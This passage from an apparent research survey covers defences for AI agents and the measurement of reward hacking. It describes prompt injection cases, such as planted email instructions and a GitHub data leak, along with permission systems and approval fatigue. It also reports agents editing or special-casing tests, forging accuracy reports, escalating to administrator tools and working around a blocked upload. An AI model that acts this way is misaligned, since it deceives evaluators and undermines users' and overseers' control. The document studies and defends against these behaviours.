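The planted text can still change a value that the program uses. If the program pays whatever amount the invoice gives, a false amount causes a wrong payment unless the policy blocks it. Debenedetti and colleagues also exclude attacks that change only the text of an answer, such as a misleading summary of an email.

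Planning in advance makes ordinary tasks harder too. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that the privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's results before seeing any, so developers must document the form of every result. A request such as "do what Alice's email asks" is harder still, since the plan depends on text that the planner can't read. Developers also have to supply the policies, and the version of CaMeL that *CapLite* (2026) tested uses a separate set for each AgentDojo setting.

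### Progent: rules that change during the task

Progent, built by Shi and colleagues, places a check between the agent and its tools without changing the agent. Its rules allow or forbid a tool, with conditions on the arguments. Rules that forbid a call take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

In Progent, a language model writes the first policy from the user's request and may propose changes as the agent learns more. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account, so the policy needs rules for reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy can limit posts to that recipient. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to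 forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent then posts the summary.

The planted message might also persuade the policy-writing model to add a rule for sending email. Progent guards against this with a solver, a program that decides logical questions exactly. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

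*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

which means that it allows nothing the old policy refused. Any other change needs approval. On AgentDojo, only 6% of the changes did.

In their main test, Shi and colleagues approved every policy change automatically to simulate a careless user. The rate of successful attacks still fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. Because the approval step never stopped anything, this result measures how well a language model writes policies. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion of it, no attack succeeded.

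Shi and colleagues say that Progent does not stop attacks that use only the access a task needs. For example, planted text might lead a travel-booking agent to choose one legitimate hotel over another. The researchers excluded two such attacks from their AgentDojo tests. Progent also doesn't check the agent's written answers, and a user who approves too much can still let an attack through.

### NOMOS: fixed rules from a written policy

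NOMOS, a system by Yu and colleagues, takes its rules from an organisation's policy document rather than from the user's request. A language model turns each clause into possible rules five times, and NOMOS keeps the rules that appear in most attempts. An ordinary program also checks each rule against the list of tools and repairs or rejects any that can't work.

While the agent runs, NOMOS makes its decisions without a language model. It accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so an agent can't make a payment just by writing that the user has approved it. The user's confirmation covers one attempt, so the agent has to ask again if that attempt fails.

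Yu and colleagues state that NOMOS governs tool calls but not the agent's written output. On the travel tasks, one attack succeeded because its goal was to make the agent write a piece of text, which needed no tool call.

### Results on AgentDojo

In CaMeL's own evaluation, as cited by Yu and colleagues, the agent completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL in the main configuration and 84% without it. Across six configurations, the loss ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points. A later benchmark, *AutoDojo* (2026), gives independent results for CaMeL. Yu and colleagues also reran Progent on the banking tasks with the same model they used for NOMOS.

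| System and test | Agent's model | Attack success, without → with | Task completion, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, *AutoDojo* | GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% → 0.0% | 66.7% → 26.3% |
| CaMeL, *AutoDojo* | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4% → 0.3% | 63.2% → 28.1% |
| CaMeL, *AutoDojo* | GPT-5.4-mini | 6.9% → 1.8% | 77.2% → 52.6% |
| Progent, Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | 79.4% → 76.3% |
| Progent, Yu and colleagues (banking only) | Gemma 4 26B | 46.5% → 5.6% | 79.2% → 62.5% |
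| NOMOS, Yu and colleagues (banking only) | Gemma 4 26B | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |

The completion rates come from runs without an attack, and those for Shi and colleagues' test were reported by Yu and colleagues. The models and tasks differ, so only the systems in the last two rows can be compared directly. Even there, the 8.3-point gap in task completion could be due to chance, because the banking setting has only 16 user tasks.

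The two systems can fail in different ways on one of those tasks, in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file but doesn't name the account. Progent derives its rules from the request, so it can't limit the payment to the right account, and a planted account number can get through. NOMOS allows payments only to accounts that the user named or has paid before, so it refuses both the planted account and the genuine one, which appears only in the bill. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out a flaw in the task itself. The planted text replaces information the agent needs to pay the bill, so the benchmark records a failure under attack whatever defence is used.

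Recent models often resist these attacks on their own, so a permission system has less to prevent. With GPT-5.4-mini, CaMeL lowered attack success by 5.1 points and task completion by 24.6 points. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested two models from 2026 on banking tasks, and no attack succeeded against either, even without a defence. The models did attempt seven calls in an attacker's favour when the permission system was active, and it blocked them all.

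New attacks can reveal weaknesses that the standard ones miss. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found that no attacks succeeded in a selection of older test cases, but 17.5% succeeded in newly generated ones. CaMeL reduced this to 2.5% while completing 27.5% of the tasks. Another defence, PromptArmor, let 7.5% of attacks through and completed 90% of the tasks. Many users would accept a few more successful attacks to get more tasks done, but a bank might not.

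### A listed supplier and the wrong amount

In an invented example, a company lets its agent pay only suppliers on a list, and no more than £5,000 at a time. A paper supplier on the list sends an invoice for £1,240, and the agent pays £2,140. The permission system's rules all work as intended and allow the payment, because the agent may use the payment tool, the supplier is on the list and the amount is below the limit.

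The cause could be an error, if the model swapped two digits, or an attack, if somebody altered the invoice. It could be gaming only if the payment helped the agent's score. Suppose the company scores the agent on how many invoices it closes within a monthly budget, and the accounting software closes an invoice after any payment. With £900 left in the budget, the agent pays £900 towards the £1,240 invoice. Its score rises, but the company still owes the supplier £340. In all these cases, the agent makes a permitted payment to a listed supplier, so the permission system does not block it.

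The company could require each payment to match a purchase order. This rule would stop both the £2,140 payment and the £900 payment. If the agent then reports that the budget is too small, the rule has removed the exploit. But if the agent can also edit purchase orders, it might change the order to £900 and pay that, which would only move the exploit. The rule would also refuse some correct payments. For example, if the supplier grants a £100 credit, the right amount is £1,140, which no longer matches the £1,240 order.

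Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their own system has this limit and does not prevent bad arguments to an authorised tool. Similarly, in tests of NOMOS, the agent made the payment the attacker had asked for in 8 of 288 attacked runs on banking tasks, but sent it to somebody the user had paid before. AgentDojo counted these as failed attacks because the attacker's account received nothing, but the user's money still went to the wrong person.

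### Agents that choose more access than they need

A permission system usually allows more than one way to do a task, and the agent decides which to use. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents choose tools with more access than necessary. They wrote 544 scenarios, each with three lower-privilege and three higher-privilege tools. Two language models and human reviewers checked that every tool could complete the task on its own. Each lower-privilege tool returned a temporary error on the agent's first call and worked on the second. The higher-privilege tools always worked.

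Six of the 11 models used a higher-privilege tool too early in more than 30% of scenarios, and Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. In one scenario, an agent had to enrol a student in a course. The ordinary enrolment tool returned a message that its service was briefly unreachable and that the agent should retry. The agent switched to an administrator's tool that bypasses the enrolment rules.

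Failures of ordinary tools caused much of this behaviour. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool in 53 scenarios (9.7%), and in 48 of them an ordinary tool had already failed. It chose the higher-privilege tool at once in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Because every ordinary tool failed at first, the rates show how agents respond to obstacles and probably overstate how often they choose excessive access when ordinary tools work.

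The agents' behaviour shows that some agents respond to an obstacle by switching to a more powerful tool, even when retrying the first one would have worked. This was neither a breach nor specification gaming, because the agents were allowed to use all six tools and did what the user had asked.

Yang and colleagues tried several ways to reduce agents' use of excessive access. Instructing agents to prefer the least privileged tool reduced it, but less reliably once tools began to fail. Ordinary safety training taught Qwen2.5-7B to refuse far more harmful requests, yet the model's use of excessive access rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

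Training aimed directly at the problem worked better. The researchers first showed the models examples of careful tool use, then rewarded them in simulated tasks. A model earned 1 point for finishing with ordinary tools, earned 0.3 for trying all of these before turning to a more powerful one, and lost 1 for turning to one too soon. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics changed little. The training tasks differed from the test tasks but followed the same pattern, with ordinary tools that fail once and then work, so the improvement may be smaller on tasks without that pattern.

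Removing the higher-privilege tools would have reduced the rate to zero in all 544 scenarios without making any task impossible. But developers can do this only if they know in advance which tools will be enough, and other tasks may need the higher-privilege ones.

### Refused work and rules that are hard to write

A strict rule also blocks legitimate work. The system in *aiAuthZ* allowed payments only to known recipients, and task completion without an attack fell from 100% to 80% because the rule blocked one legitimate payment to someone new.

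Yu and colleagues found a larger loss of usefulness in AgentDojo's Slack tasks. One rule that NOMOS generated checked an argument that some tools didn't have, so the rule never applied to those tools, and 15 of 105 attacks succeeded. After NOMOS corrected the rule, no attacks succeeded, but task completion without an attack fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. The corrected rule required the user to have named the target of each action, but in many Slack tasks the agent has to find the target by reading messages.

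Rules can have errors that are hard to notice when reading them. The language model in NOMOS turned an instruction to authenticate the customer before any other action into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it. The checking program repaired or rejected 29 of 79 proposed rules for the airline and 7 of 53 for a shop because they could not work as written.

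Another rule had a valid form but reversed the policy. The policy required a telephone company's agent to check that a bill was overdue before asking for payment. The generated rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time they make sense. Yu and colleagues caught the mistake by replaying old conversations. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

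Even a correct rule may not suit the next request. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to comment on a numbered issue on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs permission to open the issue and comment on it. If the user then asks for a summary, the agent no longer needs permission to comment. The system could clear the agent's memory and start with a new policy, but the agent would lose what it had learned. If the system keeps the memory, it has to write the new policy with untrusted text present.

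Rules are less useful when they apply to low-level actions, such as the clicks and keystrokes an agent uses to control a browser. A rule about where the agent may click puts almost no limit on what the click will do. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system that instead checks the resulting messages to the website, which show whether the agent is reading a page or deleting an account.

### Permissions that combine

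Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where developers store code. A common type of access token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project the user can reach. Summarising one project's open issues takes two read-only tools. In a reported attack, instructions planted in a public project led an agent to read its user's private projects and publish what it found. The attack required the ability to read untrusted text, read private data and publish, each of which has ordinary uses.

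Parkinson and colleagues propose that an agent may never have all three in the same session. Giving up access to private data would not reset this limit, because the agent may still remember what it read. They also suggest deducting extra access from a budget that refills over time and showing the agent the size of the deduction, so that it can choose a route that uses less. They have not yet tested whether agents would do so.

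Permissions can also combine across agents. Suppose one agent can edit the company's supplier list but can't make payments, while another can pay only suppliers on the list. Together they can pay anyone. Reviewing each agent's permissions separately would miss this because, as Miller and Shapiro pointed out, permission differs from authority. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes mapping which agents can influence one another, either directly or by writing something another agent reads. The map shows which combinations are possible, but not which ones agents will use. Surapani and colleagues list the lack of limits on combined access among the main gaps in current systems.

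### Approval prompts

A permission system can leave difficult decisions to a person. When Anthropic launched auto mode, Claude Code's default settings required users to approve each file write and shell command, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. Frequent requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve.

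Parkinson and colleagues report that users of "one vendor" approved 93% of permission prompts. The vendor is Anthropic, whose description of auto mode gives the figure without the number of prompts or the period covered. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%. Neither percentage proves that users are careless, because most requests may well be safe, and users did reject 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

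In a more direct test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

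By June 2026, 62% of users had also turned off permission prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Others had allowed every program written in Python, which is almost the same as allowing everything. Auto mode ignores such broad rules because they would let dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

The classifier also makes mistakes. In an earlier test, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees and missed 17% of the 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

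When its classifier blocks an action, Claude Code tells the model to look for a safer method and not to work around the block. It brings in a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic describes one case in which Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt, and Claude Code asked the user what to do next.

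## Experiments that lock, hide or protect the tests

A blocked agent may ask the user what to do, as Claude did when it could not upload its report, or it may find another way to score. To learn how often each happens, researchers have to block an action and count what agents do next. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) did this by changing agents' access to the tests in coding tasks. Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark goes further by protecting the grader, its files and the separate steps of longer tasks.

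### Tests that contradict the task

In an ordinary benchmark, researchers have to work out whether each pass came from an exploit. Zhong and colleagues avoided this by altering the tests to contradict the written specification. For example, a task may ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while one test requires the function to report that 7 is not prime. A correct function fails that test, so a program that passes all the tests must have departed from the specification.

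Each task has two altered versions. In the one-off version, one test expects a wrong result. The conflicting version repeats a test with a different expected result, so the same input has to produce two different outputs.

The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, which uses real projects with many files, and LiveCodeBench, a set of short algorithm problems. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the alterations. For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded an altered test if either the known correct solution or the unrepaired program passed it. This removed 8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. The final set has 349 tasks in each version. The 103 LiveCodeBench tasks had no standard solutions, so the researchers could not check them this way.

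The experiment tested eight models from 2025. By default, the agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback on which tests failed. The prompt told them not to modify the tests and to stop if a test contradicted the specification. An honest agent therefore always fails the task, ideally with an explanation.

This design counts every successful exploit, including unanticipated ones, so it is well suited to finding displacement. But some passes may come from a misunderstanding. In one run, the task was to stop a program from using an outdated setting name. Claude Opus 4.1 argued that the program still had to support the old name and gave that name priority, which is what the altered test required. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had made up an excuse or misread the task.

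### How often the models passed, and how

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. The table shows the pass rates for five of the models and the exploit each used most on these tasks. Special-casing means writing code that checks for a test's input and returns the answer that passes the test.

| Model | Exploit rate | Most common exploit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | Special-casing |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 70% | Editing the tests |
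| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% | Editing the tests |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% | Editing the tests |
| o3 | 39% | Special-casing |

GPT-5 passed only 2.9% (3 of 103) of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The rates also depended on the prompt's wording, whether agents could resubmit, and whether they could hand a task back to a person.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4 sort the exploits into four main types. Two were editing the tests and special-casing. In the third, agents changed how the program compares values, so that a comparison succeeded when it should have failed. In the fourth, they made the program track earlier calls and give a different answer the next time. Only editing the tests requires write access to them.

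The mix of exploit types changed on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5 and o3 used all four types, and each type made up more than 14% of their exploits. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder still edited the tests in more than 79% of theirs.

### Locking the tests and hiding them

Zhong and colleagues then compared three kinds of access to the SWE-bench tests.

| Access | What the agent can do | Exploits | Performance on the original tasks |
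|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Read and edit the tests | Frequent | High |
| Read-only | Read the tests | Fewer, especially for models that mostly edited tests | Better than with hidden tests |
| Hidden | Neither | Close to zero | Lower |

In the read-only runs, the researchers undid any changes to the tests before scoring, so editing a test could not earn a pass. This worked particularly well on Claude Opus 4.1, whose exploits were mostly test edits, but special-casing and altered comparisons remained possible.

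An exploit that remains after a lock is not necessarily displaced, because the agent might have used it anyway. The figures for full access give a rough idea of what to expect on the conflicting tasks if no agent switches:

| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit rate with full access | 54% | 50% |
| Share of exploits that edited the tests | 14% to 58% | More than 79% |
| Expected rate after a lock, without displacement | 23% to 46% | Below 11% |

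The other three types together made up at least 42% of GPT-5's exploits, so the remaining type made up at most 58%. The shares are approximate for this purpose because they combine runs with two different sets of tools.

GPT-5's exploit rate would therefore have been at least 23% even if the lock had worked perfectly and no run had switched to another exploit. A rate above 46% would be evidence of displacement, as would a rate above about 11% for Claude Opus 4.1. To calculate the displaced share exactly, we would need the mix of exploits in the read-only runs, but Zhong and colleagues report the mix only for their main experiment.

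Some runs do show an agent choosing another exploit because it could not use the obvious one. A longer version of *ImpossibleBench* describes a run in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 repaired a database program correctly, then found two tests that expected different results from the same input. It reasoned that its instructions did not allow it to modify the tests, so it changed the program to satisfy both. In a different task, the same model reversed a faulty test despite the instruction and admitted this in its final summary.

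GPT-5 took longer to give up on an honest solution. In one task it wrote a correct program, recognised that a test contradicted itself and declined to change the test. After five failed submissions, it altered the program so that the contradictory test passed. In these runs, only an instruction prohibited editing the tests; there was no technical lock. The researchers chose the runs as illustrations, so they show that displacement happens but not how common it is.

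Locks on ordinary project files may offer less protection than this experiment suggests. In other tests from 2026, three leading coding agents often finished tasks that a file lock should have blocked, and some did so almost every time.

### What hidden tests can show

Hiding the tests brought exploits close to zero, partly because an agent that can't see the altered test can't know that it requires a wrong answer. An agent that follows the specification fails the test, and the researchers count no exploit. The result therefore shows that agents rarely match a wrong answer by accident, not that they became more honest. Most of the few passes seem to have come from programs written to handle many possible tests.

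The lower performance on the original tasks is a real drawback of hiding the tests. Programmers use tests to learn details that a written request leaves out, such as the exact wording of an error message, and an agent that can't see the tests has to guess. Read-only tests keep those details available, but they also leave the agent able to read the answers it needs to special-case the tests. Zhong and colleagues recommend either hiding the tests or making them read-only where possible.

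A developer can avoid some of this trade-off by letting the agent read one set of tests and scoring it on a held-back set, like the one in SpecBench. This protects the score only if the agent can't access the held-back tests. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a SWE-bench Pro task in which the agent's environment contained both the known solution and the tests that were supposed to be hidden, and the agent submitted a copy of that solution.

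### The same lock on different models

The effect of locking the tests depends on which exploits a model already uses. In *EPISTEME*, Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026) ran two open-weight models on the altered LiveCodeBench tasks. Of 400 completed runs, 49 ended in an exploit. The models edited the tests in 16 of these and fitted the program to the tests in the other 33. The researchers did not lock the tests, but if a perfect lock had prevented the 16 edits and no run had switched to another exploit, 33 exploits would have remained.

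| | Qwen3-235B | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs | 197 | 203 |
| Edited the tests | 13 | 3 |
| Fitted the program to the tests | 5 | 28 |
| Exploit rate | 9.1% | 15.3% |
| Rate after a perfect lock, without displacement | 2.5% | 13.8% |

The same lock would remove almost three quarters of Qwen's exploits and about a tenth of Mistral's. A designer who tested the lock only on Mistral might conclude that agents had moved to special-casing, when most of them had been special-casing from the start. In four of the 49 runs, the test file was too broken to run, so the agent's changes may have been a repair.

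Locking the tests may stop even fewer exploits by newer models. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested three Claude models on the altered LiveCodeBench tasks with the tests left editable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 tasks (21.7%), Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180 (2.8%) and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120 (1.7%). Every pass came from special-casing and none left an edited test, so write protection would have stopped none of these exploits.

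Sonnet 5.5's results are also a small natural experiment on displacement. It passed 39 of the 90 one-off tasks (43%) and none of the conflicting versions of the same tasks. As Ghosh explains, a single special case can't satisfy two tests that expect different outputs for the same input. The model could still have edited the tests, but it never did so successfully. With 0 passes in 90 tasks, its true pass rate on the conflicting versions is probably below about 4%.

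When special-casing stopped working, this model did not turn to tampering, which counts against the idea that an agent willing to use one exploit will use whichever one remains. However, the model may have been readier to give up because two contradictory tests are easier to recognise as a mistake than one wrong answer. The task itself, rather than a restriction, also made the special case useless.

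### Longer tasks with an honest solution

Every task in Thaman's benchmark has an honest solution, unlike those in ImpossibleBench. The tasks belong to four families: building a data pipeline, searching logs, speeding up a program and reconstructing a dataset from many files. Each family has six steps, which an agent can attempt separately or in chains of up to seven tasks that depend on earlier results. Thaman tested thirteen models, each on ten instances from every family and 35 chains.

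The benchmark scores correctness and exploits separately. For correctness, a grader recomputes the expected results, often on data the agent has never seen. For exploits, fixed rules search the record of commands, file access and outputs for signs of six categories:

- Leakage: taking answers from files near the task that are not part of it.
- Tampering: changing the code, settings or files that the evaluation relies on.
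- Sequence manipulation: skipping a required step or forging its result.
- Proxy gaming: satisfying a weak format check or a substitute measure, such as a self-reported running time.
- Special-casing: fitting the answer to the visible checks.
- Denial of evaluation: trying to crash or obstruct the grader. This earns no credit, but the rules record the attempt.

Exploit rates in the separate tasks ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and rose for every model on harder versions. Sequence manipulation accounted for 31% of exploits, leakage for 24% and tampering for 19%.

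The invented accuracy figures described earlier are an example of sequence manipulation. The agent, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had read the submission checker and worked out that the checker never opened the model file. In its reasoning, it described its made-up report as prioritizing a valid submission in limited time.

The report had the right fields and the right kinds of values, so grammar-constrained decoding would have allowed it too. Locking the checker would not have helped either, because the agent only read it. Hiding the checker would have made the weakness harder to find, but a model could still guess that nobody would open the file. The grader exposed the exploit by recomputing the results.

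### What each protective measure achieved

Thaman tested four ways of hardening the environment, first one at a time and then together.

| Measure | What it does | Exploit rate | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 6.5% | |
| Reduced file access | Removes files the task does not need and makes its inputs read-only | 4.1% | 36.9% |
| Randomised outputs | Changes file names, or adds a random code that each step must pass on | 5.2% | 20.0% |
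| Hardened boundaries | Separates the grader from the agent, protects its files and rejects badly formed output | 3.8% | 41.5% |
| Step verification | Checks that the agent has carried out each step | 4.4% | 32.3% |
| All four | | 0.8% | 87.7% |

Task success was 83.2% before hardening and 82.8% with all four measures, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Only some of these measures restrict the agent. Reduced file access limits what the agent can read and change, while step verification and strict parsing fix the evaluator so that a forged or empty result no longer passes. The fall from 6.5% to 0.8% is therefore the combined effect of restriction and better evaluation. The best guide to the effect of restriction alone is the fall from 6.5% to 4.1% with reduced file access.

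The exploit rate fell by 2.4 percentage points, close to what we would expect if the measure stopped all leakage and tampering and no agent switched to another kind of exploit. Leakage and tampering made up 43% of exploits, or about 2.8 points of the original 6.5%. Displacement could explain the 0.4-point difference, but so could chance or a few exploits that the measure failed to block.

Applied singly, the four measures lowered the rate by 2.4, 1.3, 2.7 and 2.1 points, a total of 8.5. Applied together, they lowered it by 5.7 points. If each measure stops certain exploits and agents don't switch to others, the combination can't lower the rate by more than 8.5 points. If agents often switched when only one route was closed, each measure would look weak on its own, and the combination could lower the rate by more than the sum. The figures can therefore be explained without any displacement,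 although overlap between the measures could hide some.

The reduction may be larger or smaller in other environments. Thaman designed the unprotected version to resemble common practice and says it contains no deliberately added weaknesses. But it includes decoy files that the hardened version removes, and their removal may account for part of the reduction. The baseline is also higher than the average of the 13 models' published rates (about 4.6%), probably because it includes other runs, such as the chained tasks.

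### Exploits that the rules could miss

The remaining 0.8% could be old exploits that no measure blocked, new ones that agents adopted after the hardening, or both. Thaman's breakdown by category pools exploits from all models and tasks and does not show which ones made up the 0.8%.

At most about 12% of the exploits were displaced, counting only those the rules recorded. This limit (0.8 divided by 6.5) assumes that the hardening blocked every original exploit and that all the remaining ones were replacements. If some of the 0.8% were original exploits that survived, the displaced share would be lower.

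This limit holds only if the rules detect whatever exploits agents turn to. The rules check for known signs, such as a change to a protected file, and Thaman acknowledges that they may miss new strategies, so the reported rates are minimums. An agent whose usual exploits are blocked is likely to try something the designer has not listed.

A manual check of 50 runs that the rules had flagged and 50 unflagged runs found three false alarms and no missed exploits. This offers only limited reassurance because, with a sample that small, the true rate of missed exploits could still be as high as about 7% of unflagged runs, which is more than the entire exploit rate before hardening.

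The recomputed results protect better against some of these misses. An agent that switched to inventing different figures would fail the correctness check, even if the rules did not detect the switch. An exploit could succeed undetected only by obtaining the correct answer illegitimately, for example by copying it from a source that the rules do not cover.

The success rate alone can't show what the blocked agents did instead. If all the exploits that disappeared had counted as successes and been replaced by failures, the success rate would have fallen by 5.7 points. It fell by 0.4, so many agents may have switched to honest work, as o3 did in the log-file task. But some exploits, such as the invented figures, would have failed the recomputation anyway, so stopping them could not lower the success rate.

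Other ways of detecting exploits also miss some of them. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared held-back tests, language-model judges and a check for edited test files on LiveCodeBench problems. The judge worked very well in clear cases, and held-back tests added little. Judges are less reliable in larger projects. The Claude models that Zhong and colleagues used as judges caught 86% to 89% of exploits on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. Locking the tests in a large project also removes the exploits that are easiest to detect, since a program can check whether a test file has changed. The remaining exploits are in the agent's own code, where a judge may miss them.

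### Whether the two benchmarks disagree

ImpossibleBench found that exploits persisted after the tests were locked, while the Reward Hacking Benchmark found that hardening removed almost all exploits. These results are compatible because the experiments blocked different actions and left different ones available to the agent.

The read-only condition in ImpossibleBench only stopped models from editing the tests, and most of GPT-5's special-casing did not depend on editing them. Thaman blocked several kinds of exploit at once and also made forged results less likely to pass. If Zhong and colleagues had also corrected the altered tests in ImpossibleBench, a correct program would have passed, and there would have been no reason to special-case.

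An agent in the Reward Hacking Benchmark can still succeed honestly after losing an exploit, and most runs did succeed. In ImpossibleBench, honest work can't pass, so an agent that loses an exploit can only report failure or look for another one. ImpossibleBench therefore probably overstates how often agents would switch exploits in ordinary tasks.

Agents sometimes exploit tests even when they have an honest option. Zhong and colleagues also ran the judges on agents that had passed the unaltered SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench tasks. They read some of the runs the judges flagged and found that most were real exploits, including edited tests and special cases.

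To measure how much being able to solve a task honestly matters, researchers would need to apply the same lock to solvable and unsolvable versions of the same tasks and record the type of every exploit before and after. Zhong and colleagues came close by varying access to the tests on both the original and the altered tasks. But on the original tasks they measured only how many the agents passed, which may include passes gained through exploits.

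## Closing exploits one after another

Thaman hardened an environment once and cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. A designer can also keep searching the repaired environment for new exploits and repairing those. The search should eventually find none if the task has only a few exploits, but the process may never end if every repair leaves or creates others.

People have mostly closed exploits by hand. The maintainers of Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, revised 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.1 after a community review, according to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026). In 2026 several teams used AI agents to find and fix exploits, which can run many more rounds than a human reviewer.

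### How many tasks have exploits

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) released 331 exploitable environments and 3,632 recorded runs in which an agent exploited one of them. Each environment consists of a task, its files and its evaluator. They found that the exploits were specific to each task, which makes them harder to repair than a flaw in shared software.

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team collected these runs and counts 323 environments with exploits, or 16% of 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks. The team told three leading models to pass each task without solving it and did not show them the evaluator's code. Of the 4,848 runs that passed, a language model judged three quarters to be exploits and the rest honest solutions. A later paper counts 409 environments out of 1,860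 for the same 3,632 exploit runs. The whole increase comes from the Terminal Bench family, whose benchmarks overlap. For Terminal Bench 2.0 alone, the two counts are 13 and 47 of 89 tasks, so any single figure for how exploitable a benchmark is deserves some caution. The counts also don't measure how often agents cheat unprompted, because these agents were told to cheat.

Many tasks had more than one exploit. One task required the agent to set up a virtual display, and the models found three independent ways to fake evidence that the display worked. Blocking one of them leaves the other two usable.

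### The hacker-fixer loop

Zhong and colleagues, some of whom also built ImpossibleBench, published an automatic repair procedure in June 2026. It uses three agents in turn:

1. The hacker tries up to three times to pass the task without doing it. It can read the evaluator's code but not change it.
2. The fixer studies a successful exploit and edits the evaluator or the environment to block it.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly. If it passes, the loop keeps the repair. If it fails, the loop discards the repair and tells the fixer what went wrong.

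The loop ends when the hacker fails all three attempts or after ten rounds. Fixers working on different tasks can share general repairs through a common store.

The loop includes a solver because a fixer could otherwise stop any exploit by making the evaluator reject nearly everything. The hacker can read the evaluator's code, unlike an ordinary agent, and the researchers hoped this advantage would let a weak model prepare an evaluator for stronger models. They ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash and tested the repairs against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, neither of which could see the evaluator.

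| Benchmark and exploits tried | Attacking model | Success before repair | Success after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, known exploits | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, the model's own | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, the model's own | Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench, known exploits | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench, the model's own | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 17% |

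In KernelBench, agents write programs for graphics processors. The evaluator checks that each program's output is correct and compares its speed with that of a reference program. The known exploits came from public reports, 15 for KernelBench and 8 for Terminal Bench.

The finished KernelBench evaluator blocked every exploit in the test, but it also rejected every honest solution. To save time, the researchers had used a fixed reference solution instead of a solver. That solution did not use the standard method for submitting such programs, so nobody noticed when the fixer blocked that method along with the exploits. The researchers then had the fixer loosen two defences, after which Gemini's honest solutions passed 98% of the time and the exploits still failed. The same loosening applied to the evaluator from round five raised the success of known exploits from 5% to 41%, so at that stage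 largely the same defences were blocking both exploits and honest solutions.

The attacking models also wrote their KernelBench submissions once, and the researchers rescored them against each version of the evaluator. They argue that a model that gets no feedback would have submitted the same programs anyway. That is reasonable for a single evaluation, but a model in training gets feedback through its reward and can change its approach when an exploit stops earning reward.

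### Why the two benchmarks differ

All 100 KernelBench tasks in the study use the same evaluator, so a repair made for one task protects the others. The final evaluator for the task used in testing contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from that task. Terminal Bench has separate tests for each task, so only general defences carry over from one task to another.

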